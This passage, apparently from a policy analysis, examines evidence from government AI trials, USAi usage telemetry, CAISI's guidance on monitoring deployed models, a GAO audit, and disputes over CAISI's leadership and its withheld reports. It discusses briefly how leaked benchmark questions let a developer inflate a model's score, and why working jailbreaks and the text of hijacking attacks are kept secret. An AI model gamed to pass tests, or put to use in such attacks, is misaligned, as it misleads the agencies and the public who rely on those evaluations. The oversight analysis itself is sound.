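The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. But the department said that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on them, so the finding is only weak evidence that productivity did not rise. The cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved a day could still be right, since people can save that time without their department producing more. Some interviewees used the time for more strategic work, others for training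 or a walk at lunch.

For *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 non-users about eight routine tasks. The department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, age, type of job and interest in AI.

The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. Without it, the saving was only about 11 minutes. The department says AI enthusiasts would have spent longer on these tasks without Copilot, so failing to adjust for their enthusiasm hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but the department surveyed people only after months of use, and a good experience with Copilot can make someone more interested in AI. If Copilot changed people's interest, adjusting for it can distort the estimate. Adding this one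 variable also raised the estimate by about two-thirds, so other differences that nobody measured could matter just as much.

The 19 minutes also appears to be an average per task rather than a daily total, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the cross-government 26 minutes. The department's estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information, and they average 19. They add up to 155 minutes a day. Few people do all eight tasks every day, but a total that large makes me doubt how well people can estimate their own time.

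The tax authority's trial probably has the strongest design of the four. It allocated 3,000 licenses at random, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey, the authority estimated that users saved 2–3% of the working week, or about 60 minutes. That is around 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. The estimate still relies on users' own reports.

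### American state pilots

The published American figures are higher but come from weaker evidence. State employees in Pennsylvania said they saved an average of 95 minutes a day with ChatGPT, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers*. The year-long pilot involved 175 employees from 14 agencies (MyChesCo, *Revolutionizing Government Efficiency*). If the estimate is right, employees saved about a fifth of an eight-hour day, which should be measurable in their output, such as the number of requests a team completes each week.

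North Carolina tested ChatGPT for three months in 2025 in two state treasurer's offices, which handle unclaimed property and local government finance. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer (2025) reported that 85% of participants had a positive experience. Their estimates of the time they saved rose from 15–30 minutes a day in the first survey to 30–60 minutes or more in the last, according to Government Technology. A university ran the study, which guards against an agency overstating its own success, but the study still relied on employees' memories. The unclaimed property office presumably tracks how many claims it closes, and that count would have been a good check on the estimates.

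Self-reported time savings can be wrong if people forget the time they spent on prompts and corrections, or count the same saving under two tasks. In a UK trial of AI coding assistants, developers reported saving 56 minutes a day. The trial's own report warned that these estimates might overlap and be optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

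Relying on volunteers can also make a pilot overstate the average time saved, even if every participant reports perfectly. Suppose enthusiasts save 30 minutes a day and everyone else saves 10. The average saving would be 14 minutes in an office where 20% of staff are enthusiasts, but 24 minutes in a pilot where 70% are. The effect may not always be this large, since the UK business department found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen staff. However, only about 54 of its 300 diaries came from the randomly chosen staff.

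Without a comparison group, an agency also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of a quiet season, a new manager or staff getting better at their jobs with practice. Microsoft's frequent product updates were another complication in Australia's national Copilot trial because they left agencies using different versions, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations*.

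Real savings may not last either. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, warns that rising expectations may absorb the gains. If managers respond to faster work by assigning more of it, output and strain on staff both increase. The survey recommends tracking workload and wellbeing as well as efficiency.

### What USAi records and who can see it

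According to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), USAi already lets an agency see how often and how intensively its staff use AI, which models they choose, which parts of the agency they work in and what kinds of task they do. An agency can see from this that one office has nearly stopped using a model, but it would still have to ask why, because the staff may have lost trust in the model or finished a project.

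To find out whether the answers were correct, an agency has to add its own data, such as checks on a random sample of outputs, complaints from the public or decisions it later reversed.

GSA can't see other agencies' telemetry because each agency gets its own copy of USAi, including the telemetry tools. Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the separation is intentional and tied it to each agency's responsibility for its own risk decisions. The separation also helps privacy and security, because records of what tax investigators or benefits staff ask a chatbot could be sensitive, and collecting them from every agency in one place would create an attractive target for attackers.

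Without combined reports, GSA and CAISI can't easily spot problems that are rare in any one agency. Suppose a new model version left out a deadline in 1 of every 10,000 summaries, and 25 agencies each produced 2,000 summaries a month. A single agency would average 0.2 failures a month, with an 18% chance of at least one. All 25 together would average five. An analyst with the combined reports might see a pattern, while most individual agencies would see no failures and a few would see what looks like an isolated mistake.

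The separation also leaves CAISI without the data it would need to check its benchmarks. If model A beats model B on a CAISI test, neither CAISI nor GSA can look up whether A's answers also need fewer corrections in agencies that use both.

Agencies can share information voluntarily, and by December 2025 some were starting to report usage patterns to GSA. For the deadline example, monthly counts of outputs checked and serious errors found, for each model version and type of task, would be enough, so agencies wouldn't need to send any conversations. They would have to define "serious error" in the same way. GSA's work on standardizing telemetry, which Ryan Palmer mentioned in October, could help with the format, but someone would still have to check the outputs. Counts from a very small office can identify people, so GSA would need to set a minimum group size.

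GSA officials explained in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the agency runs leading models through the same performance tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. These tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters for a particular agency's work.

### Monitoring systems that keep changing

CAISI's main publication on measurement after deployment is NIST AI 800-4, which came out in the same month as the agreement. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They divide monitoring into six areas:

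- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service stays available and consistent
- how people interact with it
- security
- compliance with rules
- wider effects on people

The publication mostly documents problems and open questions, so an agency can use it as a list of what can go wrong but not as a procedure. The most basic difficulty is that the right measure depends on the use. A grants office might count wrong amounts per hundred applications, which would be useless to an office that drafts speeches. One workshop participant complained that these differences prevent organizations from building simple monitoring features into a shared platform, a problem that USAi has.

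Rao and colleagues also describe a conflict between monitoring and privacy. Reviewers need to see prompts and answers to judge quality, but these may contain personal information, and even timestamps can help identify a user. Participants were often unsure how to respond to unusual monitoring results or where to report them. Human reviewers may struggle to keep up as a system gains users. Some organizations use another AI model as the reviewer, but someone has to check that model as well.

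Employees may use personal accounts even when they have an approved tool, and USAi's telemetry would miss that use. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate in the public sector, largely because individuals adopted them on their own. A drop in recorded USAi use could mean that staff had moved to a tool nobody monitors.

Vendors' rapid releases make all of this harder, because each new version weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The model is not the only thing that changes, however, and an agency needs a different check for each kind of change:

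| What changes | How the agency can notice |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor replaces or updates the model | Run the same test cases again |
| The office receives new kinds of documents | Review a fresh random sample of real work |
| Staff check the answers less carefully | Plant some errors and count how many staff catch |

Rerunning old cases would not reveal the second problem. For example, if the grants office introduces a new form, a model can fail on half of the new applications while still reading every old one correctly.

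The random sample has to be fairly large to be very useful. Suppose 4% of a model's summaries have a serious error, and an update raises this to 8%. If the office checks 100 summaries in the month before the update and 100 in the month after, it has only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 400 in each month, the chance is about two in three. A small office could combine several months, but would then notice the problem later. OMB requires monitoring for high-impact AI without setting a sample size, so an agency could meet the requirement with checks that would usually miss a doubling of serious errors.

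### What agencies told GAO

GAO published its audit on April 13, 2026, less than four weeks after the agreement. It examined 13 AI acquisitions, including USAi, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials, including some at the Commerce Department. It chose the cases for variety, so the results don't generalize to all federal purchases of AI.

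Officials at all five agencies had trouble working out how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) staff bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract to save time, then found that the contract didn't let them require the vendor to do more testing after the award.

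All five agencies were also short of experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials on a Veterans Affairs project that uses AI to assess benefits claims said they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. CAISI may have a similar problem, since four of the eight people who wrote AI 800-4 had left NIST by the time it was published.

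GAO's main criticism was that none of the four buying agencies systematically recorded what it learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage in aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor about the problem but didn't record it, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another year. FEMA has since retired the system. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey responses because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. The department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention, but nobody recorded the lessons for them.

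GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require staff to collect such lessons and submit them to a shared repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GSA runs the repository under OMB's purchasing memo but had no process for contributing to it.

### Does shared testing replace local pilots?

Bracken reported that Palmer argued for USAi partly because federal agencies have run too many separate pilots, "solving the same problems over and over". GAO's interviews support this, since officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own. Palmer also argued that long trials can be pointless when AI improves so quickly. Pennsylvania's year-long pilot is a fair example, because by the time a state has tested a model for a year, it can probably buy a much better one.

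But the Irish trial casts doubt on whether GSA can do the testing for every agency. With one tool in one institution, the effect on quality ranged from +17% to −12% depending on the task. A shared test that averaged those two results would have shown a small benefit, which is inaccurate for both tasks. GSA could test more kinds of task, but not with each agency's own files and staff.

Repeating a trial can also be useful. If ten offices each measure time savings with a margin of error of 10 minutes, and the true effect is similar in all of them, the combined estimate has a margin of about 3 minutes. If the effect differs a lot between offices, an eleventh office learns not to rely on the others' results. The waste that GAO and Palmer describe comes mostly from pilots with incompatible designs or results that nobody shares.

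An agency can reasonably rely on another agency's trial for low-stakes work that is similar across agencies, such as cleaning up meeting notes, and monitor the results. Running its own trial makes more sense when its documents are unusual or a mistake could cause someone to lose a benefit.

Such a trial need not take much staff time. In the grants example, 32 officers would each spend 45 minutes on each of four summaries, or about 96 hours in all. Two graders, each spending 10 minutes per summary, would add about 43 hours, for a total of roughly 140. If the model saved 5 minutes a day for each of 500 employees, the office would recover that time in less than four working days. Finding someone who can design the trial and analyze the results is harder, and GAO found that agencies lack such people. CAISI could help most by providing a standard trial plan, a scoring guide and a few statisticians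 whom agencies can call.

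## Who controls the evaluations and who sees the results

In March 2026, FedScoop asked GSA about its current evaluations, its scoring rubric and its plans for publication. GSA has yet to answer most of these questions. Only partial information about the evaluations is public, mostly from interviews that GSA officials gave in 2025, and GSA still hasn't published a rubric. It promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use, but it didn't promise to share test results with anyone.

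Administrators on USAi can see some scores, but the public has to rely on press statements and leaks, as with GSA's report on Grok.

CAISI had already published long assessments of particular models, so it seemed likely to bring more openness. But since March it has lost two directors, and the Trump administration has reportedly restricted what CAISI can publish.

### Three leaders in four months

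Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Mitchell (2026) first reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns would leave the center, then corrected the story, so it is unclear whether he stayed in another role.

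Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then fighting the government in court over the ban on Claude. The timing makes this plausible, but no official appears to have confirmed it. A director who had recently worked for a developer might also have had a conflict of interest when testing its models, but there is no sign that officials gave this as their reason.

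Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary, replaced Burns the same month. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI as well. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, attributes the news to Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson. An unnamed department official added that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start.

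Not everyone accepts that account. Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about both departures in an August 13 letter. Khanna (2026) wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another, citing press reports, that the White House had "abruptly ousted" him.

Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had no permanent director on November 8, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), and there is no sign of an appointment since.

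### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, 2026). The pause would last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. According to the Journal, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause, and CAISI would continue testing models internally.

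White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her statement didn't confirm or explain the pause. The administration doesn't seem to have published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

CAISI can't have been under a lasting ban on all reports. It finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on July 23 and updated it on August 12. NIST has also kept issuing draft guidance on testing. The AP's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

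There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The order exempted Chinese models.** Both July reports fit this. But CAISI hadn't published an assessment focused on an American model since 2024, so the order would have stopped only reports that CAISI was planning or might have written later.
- **The pause was short.** Officials may have lifted it by mid-July. This fits less well with the Journal's account, because the White House didn't finalize its testing framework until August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
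- **Officials approve each report.** In that case, CAISI could still publish, but only when someone outside the center agreed.

Unlike the GLM-5.2 report, the Kimi K3 report doesn't name the American models it uses for comparison. This could reflect a new restriction on American results, or it could mean that some of the models were unreleased or that their developers had asked for confidentiality. An exemption for Chinese models seems the most likely explanation, perhaps combined with case-by-case approval, but the evidence is thin.

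Khanna was also concerned that CAISI no longer publishes results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. The June order probably isn't the original cause, because CAISI had already left such results out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report on May 1. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so it has some discretion.

Other information about federal testing is missing. In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the center's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. The White House did not release the framework it finalized in August. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for key documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, but the White House declined to produce them despite a September agreement with the group, according to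 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The evidence for these events varies in quality:

| Event | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burns's removal, April | Several news reports | The reason |
| Pause on reports, June | Unnamed sources | Its scope and length |
| Fall's resignation, July | A named Commerce spokesperson | Whether the White House forced it |
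| Reports on Chinese models, July | NIST's website | Whether anyone outside CAISI had to approve them |
| Reporting to the White House, October and November | Unnamed current and former officials | How formal the arrangement is |

Congress's questions about the missing reports had begun by June 26, when Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, though the AP dates them to August. On August 4, five Senate Democrats asked about the standards for judging whether a new model threatens national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Senator Mark Warner's office. Khanna asked for answers by September 1. There is no sign of a public reply to any of the letters.

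### Should the results be secret?

The administration's case for secrecy has to be inferred from its actions and press reports. The Journal's sources connected the pause to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Criminals could learn from a public report on such a model whether it is worth trying to access. If the report also described a working jailbreak, they could learn how to use the model once they had access.

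Executive Order 14409 partly reflects this concern. It directs the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

Secrecy also makes tests harder to game. CAISI keeps its PortBench programming tasks private for this reason. Suppose a model would normally get 80% on a 200-question test, but 20 of the questions leak and its developer trains it on the answers. If it then gets all 20 right and still gets 80% of the others, its score rises to 82%. That's enough to change the ranking of two close competitors, even though the model is no better at the work.

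A government institute can publish some security findings without giving away its tests. In July 2026, UK AISI published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced plans to test Kimi K3 in the same way. This example doesn't settle whether to publish findings about an unreleased American model, because attackers can already download and test the Chinese models.

Senator Budd (2026) makes the best case for publishing, while also taking the security risks seriously. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but argued that open findings help researchers build on one another's work and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help companies avoid insecure Chinese models. Budd asked only that the administration let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

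Khanna made the stronger claim that the missing censorship results leave a gap in the government's own ability to judge Chinese models. The lack of publication alone doesn't show this, because CAISI could run the tests and share the results inside the government. The public clearly loses information, but the effect on the government depends on whether CAISI still runs those tests and who receives the results.

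The security argument for secrecy is weak for most of the work with GSA. Attackers would gain almost nothing from learning that a model misreads 6% of grant applications or that staff save four minutes per summary. The results of hijacking tests are more sensitive, because the text of a successful attack could help someone attack agencies that use the model.

GSA could therefore share different material with different audiences. It could publish overall scores with the model version, settings and number of tasks. Agencies could also get the result on each task, which they need for the paired comparisons described earlier. Only the testers would have the unused questions and working attacks. Administrators could then use better evidence to choose models, and outsiders could at least check whether the sample was large enough to support the conclusion.

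GSA may also have a commercial reason to keep bad scores private. It negotiates discounts with the companies whose models it tests, and a vendor might offer a smaller discount after GSA published an unflattering result. There is no evidence that this has affected GSA's decisions, but the possibility is a reason not to let the people who negotiate the deals decide alone which results to publish.

### Reporting to the White House

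In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story by The Information. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

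The AP reported in November that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. This may be a later stage of the October plan or a looser arrangement. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Transformer's account of the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models partly supports this. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the government restricted access, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But the center's evaluations appear to have had little influence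 on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

Some people, whom the AP does not name, argue that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial precedent. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes results.

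Critics fear that officials could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions like this one. Burns's dismissal gives this worry some support, if Transformer is right about the reason. Cairncross's role is another concern, because he reportedly helped order the pause on publication and would now supervise some of the people who write the reports.

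CAISI was never fully independent, though. It belongs to a department run by a cabinet secretary, and Lutnick had already used CAISI's first DeepSeek assessment to promote American AI. The move would mostly replace one set of political supervisors with another that has more influence over AI policy.

No one has publicly shown that an official altered a CAISI finding, and the GLM-5.2 report, which came after the reported pause, included results favorable to a Chinese model. This is only modest reassurance, because outsiders can't see reports that officials decide not to publish. Before testing a model, CAISI could announce which benchmarks it will use and when it will release the scores, so that outsiders would notice a missing or late report.

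Political pressure seems more likely to affect some USAi measurements than others. The White House probably has little reason to care how well a model extracts dates from forms, but it might care about a score for ideological bias or a poor result for a company it favors. Agencies should be especially careful with such results if they can't see the questions and scoring rules.

### Money and staff

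The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the AP. Transformer puts the center's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80–90 million, so they differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

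The loan is probably connected to the $10 million award that GSA announced for the center's predecessor in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). If that money isn't replaced when it runs out, the center's annual funding will fall by about a third.

There is no reliable public figure for the size of the center's staff, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people. If a technical specialist costs roughly $300,000 a year, including overhead, a $15 million budget would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computing. Assigning five of them to GSA would take a tenth of the budget. GSA could perhaps reimburse the center for their time, but neither agency mentioned this when announcing the agreement.

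CAISI's staff have a good reputation. As of July, they included Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Transformer points out that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI has found fewer, though some of its findings may be classified, or the companies may not have been free to publish them.

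The center also has competition for its role. The Commerce Department isn't among the three agencies building the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing. One of the three agencies, CISA, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

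### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on June 18 that would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice the current annual appropriation. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

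The draft text, House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), wouldn't resolve the disputes over publication and independence:

- The director "may" publish assessments of models but doesn't have to. Standards, guidelines and best practices are different, because the director must publish them.
- Information that a developer gives the center would be confidential unless the developer agreed to release it. It would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.
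- The commerce secretary would appoint the director, acting through NIST's head. The bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so it wouldn't have saved Burns.
- The director would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This would provide some of the influence that supporters of the White House move want, while keeping the center in NIST.
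- The center would have no power to regulate, could hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules, and would lose its legal basis after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The duty to publish guidelines is probably the most useful part of the bill for agencies. The guidelines could cover some of the guidance promised to GSA, although the bill focuses on advanced models and security and doesn't name GSA among the agencies the director must consult.

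The bill doesn't seem to have moved since June. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee's approval on June 25 as the last action. PolicyRisk (2026), another tracker, lists a new cosponsor on July 14 but no votes by the full House as of late August, and there is no sign of one since. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though a member could introduce it again.

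### Effects on the work for GSA

Neither GSA nor NIST has announced that the agreement has ended or changed. They also have not named the people doing the work, so it is impossible to tell whether it lost anyone important when Burns was removed, Fall resigned and three officials moved.

The pause on publication probably doesn't cover the guidelines and checklists. Every account describes it as applying to reports on models, and NIST has published general testing guidance since June. So the lack of a published checklist is weak evidence that the White House blocked one. A small staff with other priorities would explain it at least as well.

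Test results are more likely to be affected. If officials restrict findings about American models, that could matter a great deal for USAi, because most of its models are American. GSA might still be able to show CAISI's results to agencies privately, but neither GSA nor NIST has explained whether this is allowed or who would have to approve it.

The new priorities could also slow the GSA work even if no one interferes with it. Transformer reports that CAISI will have a "crucial" role in the White House's voluntary standards for AI models. Its leaders are also moving closer to officials whose main concerns are national security and competition with China. When a new model worries those officials, the center will probably have to respond within days, and it can postpone less urgent work such as a checklist for a benefits office.
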